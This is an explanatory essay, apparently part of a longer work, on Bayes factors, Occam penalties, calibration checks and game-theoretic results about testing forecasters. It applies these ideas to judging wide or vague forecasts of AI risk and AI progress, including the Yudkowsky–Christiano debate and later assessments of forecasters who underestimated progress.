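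Suppose the true rate is 0.6. Over 100 events, the forecaster who says 0.6 should beat the one who says 0.9 by about 31 nats, and ten events are enough on average for odds of 20 to 1. But she should beat the one who says 0.5 by only about 2 nats over 100 events. Odds of 20 to 1 take 3 nats, so she needs some 150 events. Even then, the forecaster who says 0.5 would still be ahead by luck in about one in ten series of that length.

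So it takes many results to distinguish someone who honestly claims to know a little from someone who is flipping a coin. AI risk models seldom have 150 independent results. Many incidents involve agents built on the same underlying system, so 150 incidents may provide much less evidence than 150 independent results would. If a wide model and a coin-flip have similar scores after twenty results, the wide model isn't necessarily empty.

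The bottom row is less favorable to wide models. If the true rate is 0.9, a forecaster who always says 0.5 falls behind one who knows the rate by almost 37 nats per 100 events, and about eight events should be enough for odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the better-informed forecaster. A wide model loses little when there is little to know, but it soon falls far behind a forecaster who has the knowledge it lacks.

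A person choosing what to observe can use the same arithmetic in advance. Van Dongen and colleagues rate a test by how far they expect it to move the log Bayes factor, in either direction. In the example of the four quarters, a reader who considers the two models equally likely should expect it to move by about 1.4 bits. If the sharp model had given the first quarter a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, she should expect about 3 bits. Van Dongen and colleagues conclude that specific predictions deserve credit in Bayesian statistics too, because they make a test more informative. The calculation can therefore reflect Popper's preference for risky predictions without an extra rule in favor of bold theories.

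### A fair coin and an unfamiliar one

Two models can give the same forecast for the first result and still differ in content. Suppose a coin is fair under one model, while under the other its chance of heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Heads has a probability of 1/2 on the first toss under both models, so that toss can't favor either.

The two models' predictions differ from the second toss on. The fair-coin model always gives heads a probability of 1/2, because its bias is fixed. Under the other model, a first head is evidence that the coin favors heads, so the probability of a second head rises to 2/3, and then to 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 if heads keep coming. The likelihood of a series is the product of these predictions. Five heads in a row therefore have a likelihood of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6, or 1/6, under the model with the unknown bias. Under the fair-coin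 model the likelihood is 1/32, so the run favors the unknown bias by more than 5 to 1.

A balanced series instead favors the fair coin. For a particular sequence of ten tosses with five heads, the fair coin's likelihood is 1/1024. A formula in Stolcke and Omohundro's report gives the unknown-bias model 1/2772, so the sequence favors the fair coin by about 2.7 to 1. The best setting of the unknown bias is one half, which fits the sequence exactly as well as the fair coin does, so the whole difference is the Occam factor. This difference grows slowly with more tosses, and a hundred tosses with fifty heads would favor the fair coin by only about 8 to 1.

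Two people who give a new agent a 50% chance of breaking its operator's rules in its first long test may differ in the same way. One thinks each test is a toss-up. The other thinks the agent either has a tendency to break rules or lacks one, and has no idea which. Asking for their forecasts for the first test won't reveal this difference, but asking what they would forecast after five violations in a row will. The first person would still say 50%, while the second, if she reasons as in the coin example, would say 6/7, or about 86%. If a risk model is wide because its holder is ignorant, it should narrow as results come in, and the holder can say beforehand by how much.

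### Why the vacuous and evasive models escape

The Occam penalty reduces a model's likelihood, but a vacuous model has no definite likelihood because it allows every probability from 0 to 1. (Some models allow a narrower range, and comparing those takes more care.) In the example of the four quarters, it would be a mistake to assign the vacuous model a probability of 0.25 for each quarter and conclude that it lost by 2.8 to 1, because its holder never made that forecast.

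Jefferys and Berger had this problem with the fudged Newtonian theory. It could be adjusted to fit almost any shift, so they found it hard to say what it predicted. They had to supply a distribution themselves, and they based it on what astronomers knew independently of the Mercury measurement. A disturbance of 100 arc-seconds per century, for example, would also have affected the orbits of Venus, Earth and Mars, and astronomers would have noticed. Jefferys and Berger therefore chose a standard deviation of 50. Once the theory had this distribution, the Occam penalty applied to it as it would to any other wide model.

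Someone with a vacuous theory may not accept a distribution that somebody else chose, but she may accept some restrictions on it. Jefferys and Berger also considered every distribution that was symmetric around zero and became thinner further out. Even with the distribution most favorable to the fudged theory, the evidence favored Einstein's theory by about 15 to 1. If someone with a vague AI risk model grants only that mild outcomes are more likely than extreme ones, that may be enough for a useful bound.

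The holder of an evasive model avoids the Occam penalty by claiming the likelihood of whichever version best fits the result and leaving out the Occam factor. If a break-in is reported in the third quarter, she says the model predicted that quarter all along and claims a likelihood of 1. She appears to beat the wide model by 4 to 1, as she would have for any other quarter. Although she has predicted nothing, after ten such questions her apparent lead is 4 to the power of 10, or more than a million to one.

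The evasive model's holder makes claims for the four quarters that add up to 4. Dividing each claim by that sum gives 0.25, the same as the wide model's forecast. The honest version of the evasive model is therefore a wide model, and the Occam factor is exactly the penalty that the evasion avoided. If the holder were more willing to explain some outcomes than others, the honest version would spread its probability less evenly.

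Statisticians face the same problem when they fit curves to data. A curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through every point. Jefferys and Berger show one that passes exactly through seven of Galileo's measurements of a falling ball and makes absurd predictions for drops from greater heights. Stolcke and Omohundro's learning method starts with a model that stores every sequence in the sample and assigns each a probability equal to its frequency. No model can fit the sample better, but this one gives zero probability to any other sequence. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, draw such an overfitted model as a single spike at the observed data.

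The likelihood alone doesn't reveal the evasion, because someone who really had been certain of the right quarter would also have a likelihood of 1. Telling the two people apart requires a record of what each said before the result.

### Whether the penalty punishes humility

The obvious objection is that this calculation rewards overconfidence. Suppose an honest forecaster doesn't know when a report will come, so she gives each quarter a 25% chance. A pundit gives the first quarter 70% on a hunch. If the report happens to come in January, the calculation favors the pundit by 2.8 to 1.

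A reader who has seen only this one result can't tell a hunch from knowledge, and a factor of 2.8 is suitably small for such a modest success. If the pundit is bluffing, more questions will show it. If all four quarters are equally likely, he should lose about 0.6 bits on average with each further question, so after twenty questions he should be behind by about 12 bits, or some 5,000 to 1. The calculation depends only on the two forecasters' predictions, not on how modest or careful either of them was.

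It contains no general preference for sharp models either. MacKay points out that people may favor simple theories in the prior odds, on grounds of taste or past experience, but that the penalty appears even if they don't. Anyone with good reasons to prefer a wide model can also put those reasons in the prior odds. Suppose a reader knows that confident forecasts of technology have often failed, and so starts with odds of 10 to 1 for the wide model over the pundit. After the pundit's success in January, her odds are still about 3.6 to 1 for the wide model. He would need three successes in a row for her odds to favor him. But she has to settle the prior odds before she sees the result, and use each reason only once. If she starts at 10 to 1 and then also dismisses the Bayes factor as the pundit's luck, she has counted his unreliability twice.

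Fowlie defends the same separation of prior odds from evidence in a much more extreme case. He compares two simplified theories of the mass of the Z boson, a particle. One of them gives the observed mass only if two enormous numbers cancel almost perfectly, and the Bayes factor against it is therefore about 10³². Hossenfelder had objected that a more rigid theory need not be a better description of nature. Fowlie grants that a physicist might have had reasons to favor the theory with the cancellation by 10³² beforehand, and would then end up undecided. But the observation would still have changed her odds by that factor, and her earlier preference would not justify leaving it out.

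A reader also doesn't have to discard the less probable model. MacKay notes that an ideal Bayesian forecast averages the models' predictions, weighting each by its model's current probability, instead of choosing one model. If the reader began with even odds, then after the pundit's success she should give his model a weight of about 74% and the wide model 26%. On the next question of the same kind, her own probability for the pundit's favorite should be 58% rather than his 70%, because the wide model still makes her forecast more cautious.

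The complaint does have force when a wide model learns quickly. Lotfi and colleagues point out that vague early predictions lower such a model's score even if a few results are enough to make it excellent. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. One model always gives heads a probability of 80%, and the other starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After ten tosses with nine heads, the fixed model is ahead by about 3 to 1. But the other model now gives heads a probability of 83%, so it should predict the next toss better. After a hundred tosses with ninety heads, the model that learns is ahead by about 3 to 1.

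Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the full likelihood evaluates a model as it stood before any data, while people often want to know how well it will predict future data. As a partial remedy, they propose scoring a model only on later data, after it has learned from the earlier part. Someone deciding whose forecasts of AI to use in 2028 could do the same, leaving out the years in which a wide model was still learning. But those years have to be included when judging whether the model's holder already knew in 2026 how AI would develop.

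## Checking calibration, and what calibration cannot show

A Bayes factor compares two models, but a reader often has only one forecaster's record. She can still check whether he is calibrated. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the statistician Philip Dawid's description of the check. For each probability a weather forecaster used, the reader finds the days on which he gave rain roughly that probability and sees how often it rained.

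Some forecasters are badly calibrated. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a probability of 65% to rosy scenarios, such as a Dow Jones index of 36,000, and only 15% of these came true. Pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios, such as the disintegration of Canada, and only 12% came true.

Smaller errors take many forecasts to detect. If a forecaster's 70% really means 70%, the share of those events that occur will typically differ from 70% by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), where n is the number of independent forecasts. That is 10 percentage points for 20 forecasts and 4.6 points for 100. If his "70%" events happen only half the time, there is still a one-in-four chance that at least 12 out of 20 will occur, and 12 out of 20 wouldn't look suspicious.

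Low probabilities are harder to check. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of twenty independent events a 5% chance, there is a 36% chance that none will occur. It takes 59 such forecasts to have a 95% chance that at least one event occurs.

To check the whole scale, a reader can average the gaps between the stated probabilities and the frequencies, giving more weight to the probabilities the forecaster used more often. In *Calibrated Forecasts*, the game theorist Sergiu Hart (2022) considers a forecaster who knows the true probability every day but rounds it to one of ten values (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%). Hart calculates that after 1,000 days, this forecaster's average gap should be no more than 10 points. A more careful calculation reduces this to 760 days.

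### What the Brier score adds

Calibration is only one part of accuracy. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score, for which lower is better, into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the reliability term, we group the forecasts by stated probability, square the gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event happened in that group, and average the squares, weighting each group by its size. Despite the term's name, lower values are better, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero. Resolution is the same weighted average, but of the squared gaps between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. It is high if the forecaster separates cases in which the event happens often from cases in which it happens rarely. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself, so it depends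 only on the events.

In an invented example, four people forecast the same 100 events, 40 of which happen. The uncertainty term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for all four forecasters.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | How often those events happened | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 40% every time | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Sam | 70% for 40 events, 20% for 60 | 70% and 20% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
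| Tess | 90% for 40 events, 10% for 60 | 70% and 20% | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.202 |
| Vic | 70% for 40 events picked at random, 20% for 60 | 40% and 40% | 0.06 | 0 | 0.30 |

Ruth and Sam are both perfectly calibrated, but only Sam can tell the events apart. His resolution is 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)², or 0.06, which equals his lead over Ruth. On the log score he leads by about 18.5 bits. Ruth still knows something, because she had to get the overall rate right in advance. If she had said 50% every time, she would have scored 0.25.

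Tess is overconfident, but she beats Ruth because she separates the events as well as Sam does. Her error is also easy to correct, since anyone with her record can see that events she gives 90% happen 70% of the time, and events she gives 10% happen 20% of the time. Hart mentions a more general result from his work with Dean Foster, that someone who sees another person's forecasts can produce forecasts that are sure to beat that person's Brier score by its full calibration error. This kind of correction would not help Ruth, because her forecasts contain no information about which events are more likely.

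Vic's forecasts are as sharp as Sam's, since he uses each probability as often as Sam does. But sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes. Vic assigned his probabilities at random, so he scores worse than Ruth.

### Honest width and needless width

A reader should therefore value sharpness only in a calibrated forecaster. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives the rule as maximising sharpness subject to calibration, and applies it to forecasts that give a whole distribution for a quantity such as wind speed. A forecaster could do the same for the number of break-ins by AI agents next year.

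The calibration check for a quantity starts with the percentile at which each result fell in its predictive distribution. A calibrated forecaster's percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they bunch in the middle, his distributions are too wide, so the check exposes a forecaster who exaggerates his doubts. If they pile up at both ends, his distributions are too narrow. A steady increase in their frequency from one end to the other indicates bias.

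But it doesn't expose every kind of needless width, as Gneiting and colleagues showed by simulating 10,000 forecasts. For each forecast, the computer drew a number to represent the current state of the atmosphere, then drew the result from a bell curve centred on that number. The "ideal" forecaster knew the number and gave the correct bell curve. The "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always gave the long-run distribution of results. The "unfocused" forecaster knew the number but mixed the correct curve with one shifted to the left or right at random. "Hamill's" forecaster, named after the researcher who devised it, gave each task to one of three students, each biased in a different way.

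| Forecaster | Results inside the 90% range | Average width of that range | Average log score, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | −1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | −1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | −1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | −1.75 |

All four look calibrated, and their percentiles were also spread almost evenly, so we can tell who knew more only from the widths and the scores. The ideal forecaster cannot narrow her range further without missing too many results, because the remaining spread is chance. The climatological forecaster's range is 1.36 units wider because he ignores the state of the atmosphere.

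Like an honest 50%, this extra width is a fault only if someone could have done better. Once a calibrated rival consistently gives narrower ranges, the information needed to narrow them evidently exists, and the forecaster can no longer attribute the width to unpredictable weather. The unfocused forecaster has less excuse, since he had the information and gave a vaguer forecast than it supported.

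The rule has exceptions. Gneiting and colleagues call it a conjecture, and they construct forecasts that meet a standard condition for calibration but are sharper, on average, than the ideal forecaster's. These forecasts meet the condition because their errors on one occasion cancel those on another. They also prove that a forecaster who gives the same distribution every time cannot do this. A reader can guard against the problem by also checking a proper score, such as the log or Brier score. A forecaster expects to do best on a proper score by stating her real probabilities.

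With real data, coverage figures may do little to distinguish forecasting methods, even when there are many forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues also compared three ways of forecasting wind speed at an American wind farm two hours ahead, using 5,136 forecasts from each. The 90% ranges contained 89.2%, 90.4% and 88.4% of the actual wind speeds, so all three methods were close to calibrated and had to be ranked by some other measure.

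### How to become calibrated without knowing anything

A forecaster can sometimes make herself calibrated by choosing how to word the question. Suppose she is forecasting whether each of fifty AI developers will pause some of its training this year. For each developer, she tosses a coin to pick either "it will pause" or "it will not pause", and gives the statement she picked a probability of 50%. About half of these statements will come true whatever the developers do, because she picked them at random.

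Foster and Vohra proved a stronger result in 1998. Even if someone else chooses the questions, a forecaster with no knowledge can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, as long as she can partly randomize her forecasts.

She needs the randomness because, as *U-Calibration* (2023) points out, an opponent can defeat any fixed forecasting rule. He can choose rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and no rain otherwise, which makes every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster randomises, he may know her method and all her past forecasts, but he has to choose today's weather without knowing today's forecast. She needs only a little randomness. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes a method by Sham Kakade and Dean Foster in which a fixed rule produces a number and only the rounding is random.

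Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve chance. Each day she can work out the probability of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest permitted value. Over a long enough period, the frequencies of rain will match her forecasts, so she has a good reply to every strategy she knows.

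The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, covers the case in which the forecaster doesn't know the rainmaker's strategy. It applies to two-player games in which both players have finitely many options and may randomise. If a player can reach a certain average result against every strategy when she knows it in advance, then she also has a single randomised strategy that reaches that result against all of them. This step is valid for such games, although it looks like a fallacy. Hart compares it to inferring from "every child has a mother" that one woman is the mother of all children. So even without knowing the rainmaker's strategy, the forecaster can expect the same average gap of no more than 10 points after 1,000 days.

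According to Hart, several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and seven years passed between the technical report and publication. Foster and Vohra conclude that calibration is a weak standard. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated, and so is one who correctly alternates between 0% and 100%.

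A reader can make the check stricter by dividing the record into smaller groups. Foster and Vohra describe a pattern of two dry days followed by two wet ones, repeated forever. A forecast of a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated overall, and also on odd days and even days separately. But it always rains on the day after two dry days, so checking only those days would show that the forecast is miscalibrated.

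Checking calibration within finer groups will expose a forecaster who simply repeats the base rate, but not necessarily one who knows how to randomise. Foster and Vohra report a later theorem that an ignorant forecaster can eventually become calibrated in every group that a computer program could pick out from past results and forecasts. This may take a very long time, and even then her forecasts will only agree with the past record. She will have no better idea of what happens next.

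### Passing other tests without knowledge

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a large class of tests share calibration's weakness. Suppose a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, and anyone who announces the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then somebody who knows nothing can also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever the outcomes are.

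The proof again uses a game, with Nature in the rainmaker's role. If Nature chose by lottery among several ways of generating the weather, the forecaster could combine them into one set of probabilities. These would be the true probabilities, so by assumption she would pass by announcing them. A version of the minimax theorem then gives her one randomised strategy that passes whatever Nature does. Foster and Vohra explain that keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because she can treat a mixture of possible tests as one test. The game theorist Eran Shmaya extended the result to practically every test that compares successive forecasts with what happened.

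The theorem is consistent with the table of four forecasters, in which Ruth's lack of resolution was obvious. Failing everyone whose resolution is below 0.05 would fail Ruth, but it would also fail an expert on fair coins. The expert knows the true probability of every toss, but her resolution is zero because every toss is equally likely to come up heads. A test that never fails someone for an honest 50% must therefore pass some ignorant people too.

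Olszewski and Sandroni's *Falsifiability* (2011) applies this reasoning to Popper's demand that a theory rule something out. Their 2008 working paper of the same name begins with an urn of balls in several colours. Alice, who is testing experts, wants to learn what is in the urn, and Bob claims to know. She offers him money to name at least one colour that cannot be drawn, and fines him if a ball of that colour comes out.

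Suppose there are ten colours, the payment is 2 and the fine is 10. An informed Bob can name the least common colour. Its probability is at most 10%, so his expected fine is at most 1 and he accepts. An ignorant Bob can pick a colour at random. His expected fine is then 1 whatever the urn contains, so he accepts too. If Alice reduced the payment to 0.5, the ignorant Bob would refuse, but so would an informed Bob who knew that all ten colours were equally common. So no payment attracts every informed expert while putting off the ignorant one.

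More data doesn't help Alice. In the full model, she can watch an endless series of results, set any fine and make the payment as small as she likes, while Bob considers only the worst case. He must submit his theory at the start, and whatever has happened so far, the theory must rule out some further series of results. Olszewski and Sandroni chose these unrealistic conditions to make things as hard as possible for Bob, and he still profits from accepting.

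Bob forbids very little, and he chooses what to forbid at random. Suppose each result is a 0 or a 1. Bob picks a random sequence of ten digits and predicts that the first ten results will not match it exactly. He does the same for the next eleven results, the next twelve, and so on. His theory is falsifiable forever, but the chance that it ever fails is below 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + …, or one in 512. If the fine is larger, he can start with a longer sequence.

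Popper could fairly reply that he wanted theories that rule out a lot, and Bob's rules out hardly anything. Olszewski and Sandroni considered this in the urn example. If Alice insists that Bob rule out five of the ten colours, an informed Bob may have to rule out colours he knows are possible. She has to pay him more for that risk, and the higher payment attracts the ignorant Bob again. So in fields where chance plays a large part, a demand for bold predictions can deter ignorant experts only if it also deters some knowledgeable ones. An AI risk model therefore deserves little credit just for being falsifiable and not yet falsified.

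### What the theorems assume

The theorems describe what a strategic forecaster could do. Forecasters who don't plan around the test can still fail it, as Tetlock's optimists and pessimists did. The theorems also prove that a suitable way of randomising exists, but don't always show how to find it. So a poor record is still good evidence against a forecaster, and stronger than the evidence a calibrated record gives in her favor.

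They also assume that Alice has no prior beliefs about how the results might arise, that she wants to pass every true expert in every possible world, and that Bob may propose any theory. Relaxing these assumptions restores some of her ability to test experts. Stewart, an economist at the University of Toronto, shows that testing generally works if she has these beliefs and accepts a small probability, judged by them, of failing a true expert. Most readers of AI forecasts have such beliefs.

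Other researchers restrict what the expert may propose. *Claim Validation* (2014) finds that experts can avoid rejection if they are allowed to stay sceptical of any general claim, however much evidence supports it, but that a tester can reject them if they have to accept that well-supported claims are probably true. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) requires the expert to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An expert who knows how the results arise passes, and an ignorant one cannot manipulate the test. The test works only for theories whose holders can learn from data in a regular way, as they can with standard statistical models.

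We expect an ignorant forecaster's wide model to narrow as results come in, and that last test adds a deadline. If she says it is too early to know how often agents will break their operators' rules, a reader can ask when she expects to know. An answer such as "by the end of 2028 I will give a range no more than ten points wide" commits her to a narrower forecast by a set date, even though her present one is wide.

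Alice can also do better by changing the contract. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no contract which only rewards success can separate informed from ignorant experts, even if becoming informed costs almost nothing, but that some contracts that punish failure can. In their example, based on Popper's swans, Bob receives a small payment in advance. His theory determines a date after which it assigns a very low probability to a first non-white swan appearing. If every swan is white up to that date and a non-white one appears later, he pays a fine much larger than that payment.

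An informed Bob accepts the contract because he knows the fine is unlikely. If Bob is ignorant and considers the worst case, he refuses, because a long enough run of white swans followed by a black one would probably catch him however he randomises. Olszewski and Sandroni admit that he fails only on such histories, and the run might have to be extremely long. Ignorant experts can therefore be detected in principle, but the contract would be of little use to someone who has to judge an AI forecast within a few years.

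*Redeeming Falsifiability?* (2023) changes a different assumption by letting experts do further research. Its expert knows the current state of the field but not the true process. Under these conditions, falsifiability can again distinguish experts from non-experts. This model resembles AI research more closely than one in which Bob knows either the exact contents of the urn or nothing.

### Comparing rival forecasters

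The most practical solution is to test forecasters against each other. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) note that a tester who rejects her only expert must still rely on something else, such as another expert or her own intuition, so she is already making a comparison. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on their reputations can identify that expert. The test needs no prior knowledge of those probabilities and can reach any desired precision within a fixed time.

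Bayes factors help explain why a rival forecaster matters so much. Suppose Sam announces the true probabilities and Vic tries to bluff. At every stage, the expected value of the Bayes factor for Vic over Sam is 1. Because the factor cannot be negative, it can only rarely become large. The chance that Vic is ever ahead by 20 to 1 is at most one in twenty, and he cannot raise this limit by randomising his forecasts. He will fall behind if he keeps making forecasts that clearly differ from Sam's, and if his forecasts are nearly the same, a reader loses little by listening to him.

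When Vic is tested alone, he can pass because a lottery over possible worlds is equivalent to one world with blended probabilities, and he could announce those probabilities as the truth. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain that this equivalence no longer holds once another expert knows which world is real. Her forecasts will then be better than the blend.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, compare experts by checking whether each one is calibrated given what the others said. Ruth, for example, gave all 100 events a 40% chance and was perfectly calibrated. But 28 of the 40 events that Sam put at 70% happened, and only 12 of the 60 that he put at 20% did. Ruth fails the test because her 40% was too low for the first group and too high for the second. Sam passes because his forecasts matched the results in both groups, and Ruth's forecasts, which were all the same,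 can't be used to divide those groups further. A true expert passes this test whatever the others do, while false experts fail except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

If nobody in such a comparison is informed, the winner may only be less ignorant than the others. For example, Ruth would easily beat Vic, and a reader who had never heard of Sam might conclude that the events were unpredictable beyond their base rate. Feinberg and Stewart show that a similar test can prevent several false experts from all passing at once, even when no true expert takes part, but a test that does this will fail some true experts.

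Checking one forecaster against another also takes a lot of data. If two forecasters each use ten different probabilities, there are 100 combinations to check. At 100 forecasts for each combination, both would have to answer the same 10,000 questions. Comparing log scores directly takes far fewer questions, and should favor Sam over Ruth by 20 to 1 after about two dozen events.

### What carries over to AI risk

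AI forecasters rarely have a thousand settled questions, so few of them could exploit the Foster–Vohra result. A forecaster with a short record can more easily look well calibrated by choosing the questions. For example, one could add thirty near-certainties, such as whether a leading developer will release another model this year, and give them all 97%, without making any difficult predictions. Comparing the forecaster with rivals on the same questions would remove most of the benefit, since the rivals would also have said 97%.

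Errors on one kind of AI question can also hide errors on another. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 70% to each of 100 statements, 50 about test scores and 50 about new laws. If 45 of the statements about scores and 25 of those about laws come true, the total is 70 out of 100 and she looks perfectly calibrated. But 90% of the statements about scores came true and only 50% of those about laws, so her forecasts were too low for scores and too high for laws. A reader should check each kind separately, and choose the division before looking at the results, because someone who tries enough divisions afterwards will find a group in which any forecaster did badly by chance. Dividing a short record also leaves even fewer forecasts in each group, and with ten forecasts of 70%, anything from five to nine successes would be unremarkable.

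The results are also not independent. One unexpected advance could make forecasts about test scores, revenue and cyberattacks wrong at the same time, and a forecaster who repeats the same year-end prediction every month has not made twelve separate predictions. Gneiting and colleagues warn that such dependence often hampers formal tests of calibration. AI forecasters also have far less data than weather forecasters.

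Published forecasts may also change what happens. Suppose a respected forecaster puts the chance of a break-in by a developer's agents at 80%, and the developer tightens its controls in response. If this happens regularly, her high forecasts will rarely come true, and her poor calibration would be a sign that people listened to her. She can only use this defence where there is evidence that the developer acted on her warning. She could avoid the problem by giving separate forecasts with and without the tighter controls.

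When there are only a few results, forecasters' willingness to take risks may also be informative. In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, Barreras and colleagues (2019) design a contract that compares competing forecasts and that only informed experts accept, even if there is just one result to judge by. It relies on the experts' uncertainty about how much their rivals know, which gives a bluffer reason to fear that a rival is better informed. Public bets between AI forecasters put similar pressure on them, although someone may also refuse a bet because she dislikes gambling or expects that no one will be alive to pay her.

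Calibration is hardest to check for forecasts of catastrophe, because checking it requires a group of similar events. To distinguish someone whose 1% is accurate from someone whose 1% should be 5%, we would want at least a hundred independent forecasts, and nobody will observe a hundred separate chances of human extinction. The usual substitute is a forecaster's record on nearer-term questions. A good record of forecasting AI test scores makes her forecast of catastrophe more credible to the extent that both depend on the same knowledge, such as how quickly AI capabilities improve. It provides little support for her views on whether a much more capable system would turn against its developers.

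## Checking whether anyone predicts AI behaviour better

Many people who warn about AI give forecasts with wide ranges for the next few years, or none at all. They say that nobody knows when asked what next year's systems will do. Critics consider this a fault in anyone who claims to understand AI, while defenders consider it honest.

The critics reason that someone who understands how a thing works should be able to predict something about what it will do next. A chemist who understands a reaction can say roughly how hot the flask will get. If a writer understands AI well enough to foresee that it will escape human control, her predictions about the next few systems should be at least a little more specific than those of someone without that understanding. If they aren't, her theory has added nothing to her forecasts, and readers have no evidence beyond her word that the theory is good.

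The defenders reply that someone can know a lot about one thing and little about another. A chemist, for example, can't say which molecule will react first, and her theory explains why. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar point in an online argument in 2022. Yudkowsky had said that forecasts on the site Metaculus put the arrival of general AI too late, and critics wanted to see his own forecasting record. Bensinger answered that a person can think one estimate is wrong, on an unusually hard question, without claiming to be good at forecasting in general. He explained that, in Yudkowsky's view, AI advances through separate inventions, so predicting four of them correctly would not show much ability to predict the fifth.

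Both arguments depend on what other people could have predicted, which a reader can check. She chooses the questions and a cut-off date, asks the holder of the wide model and a rival to answer them from the same public information, and compares their log scores. She has to name the rival in advance, because if she compares the wide model with five hundred forecasters who know nothing extra, about 25 will beat it by a margin that luck produces only one time in twenty. If the named rival wins by more than luck can explain, the extra width was needless. If he doesn't, this comparison hasn't shown that the width was needless, but a better-informed rival still might.

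Employees who have used an unreleased system have information that outsiders lack, so it is fair to compare an outsider's forecasts with theirs only once theirs are published. After that, outsiders should take the employees' forecasts into account.

### Unpredictability as a forecast

The claim that AI is unpredictable is itself a forecast, because it implies that everyone who tries to predict AI will do badly. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who disagreed with Yudkowsky about how smoothly AI would progress, complained in the same exchange that people who say a forecasting method "doesn't work" should name one that works better. Otherwise they can wait for others to make forecasts and pick out the bad ones.

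Bensinger suggested a way to make Yudkowsky's view testable. Given a portfolio of 50 tasks, Yudkowsky would expect everyone to do relatively poorly at predicting how well AI performed on them over the next five years. He would also expect more sudden jumps in performance than Christiano would. Bensinger didn't specify the tasks, or say how poor the forecasts or how sudden the jumps would have to be to support Yudkowsky's view.

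This example uses invented figures. For each of 50 tasks, we divide the possible scores five years later into four ranges. The even model gives each range 25%. A trend-follower gives 70% to the range the recent trend points to and 10% to each of the others. If the trend points to the right range for 35 tasks, the trend-follower finishes about 32 bits ahead of the even model, which would refute the claim that nobody can forecast these tasks. With 24 correct, the two are almost level, and with only 15, the trend-follower finishes about 24 bits behind. These totals treat the tasks as independent, which AI results seldom are, so the portfolio should include tasks that draw on different abilities.

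The prediction about jumps needs its own score. We could call a year's gain a jump if it is more than three times the average gain of the previous two years. Yudkowsky might then predict that at least 15 of the tasks will show a jump, and Christiano that at most 5 will. If progress turned out smooth but everyone still forecast it badly, the claim about forecasters would hold but the claim about jumps would fail. That would be a poor result for Yudkowsky's theory, because forecasters can do badly for reasons unrelated to separate inventions, such as a shared bias in one direction.

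### Who did better on AI progress

Forecasters of AI in 2025 and 2026 did have such a bias. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd found that his own March 2025 article had also underestimated progress, although readers had accused it of repeating company hype. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

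Domain experts also did better than superforecasters in an earlier tournament. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that later occurred, while domain experts gave 24.6%. If every forecast had equalled its group's average, the experts would have scored about 1.3 bits better than the superforecasters on each result. Knowing about AI therefore seems to have helped people forecast it, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that nobody can forecast AI.

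But these figures show that the superforecasters were too confident that progress would be slow, not too uncertain. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gave 50% to a result that occurred would have scored better than someone who gave it 9.7% or 24.6%. A wider forecast would have served the superforecasters better, so the critics' complaint about needless width doesn't apply to them.

The company leaders are harder to judge. They had seen systems that outsiders hadn't, so their success doesn't show that outsiders could have matched it. Todd came up with his rule for correcting their promises after seeing the results, so it would be stronger evidence if it held for the next 18 months. The rule is also fairly vague, since six months and 18 months are very different deadlines for someone preparing safeguards.

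Astral Codex Ten's November 2026 post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* offers two explanations for the repeated underestimates. One is that they are all the same error. AI capabilities rise together, so a forecaster who misjudged the overall pace between 2022 and 2026 would miss on almost every question, and even a well-calibrated forecaster is sometimes wrong. The other is that the usual method fails for AI. Superforecasters typically start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly, while the people who did well on AI relied on a big idea, such as the "scaling laws" that relate a system's performance to the resources used to train it.

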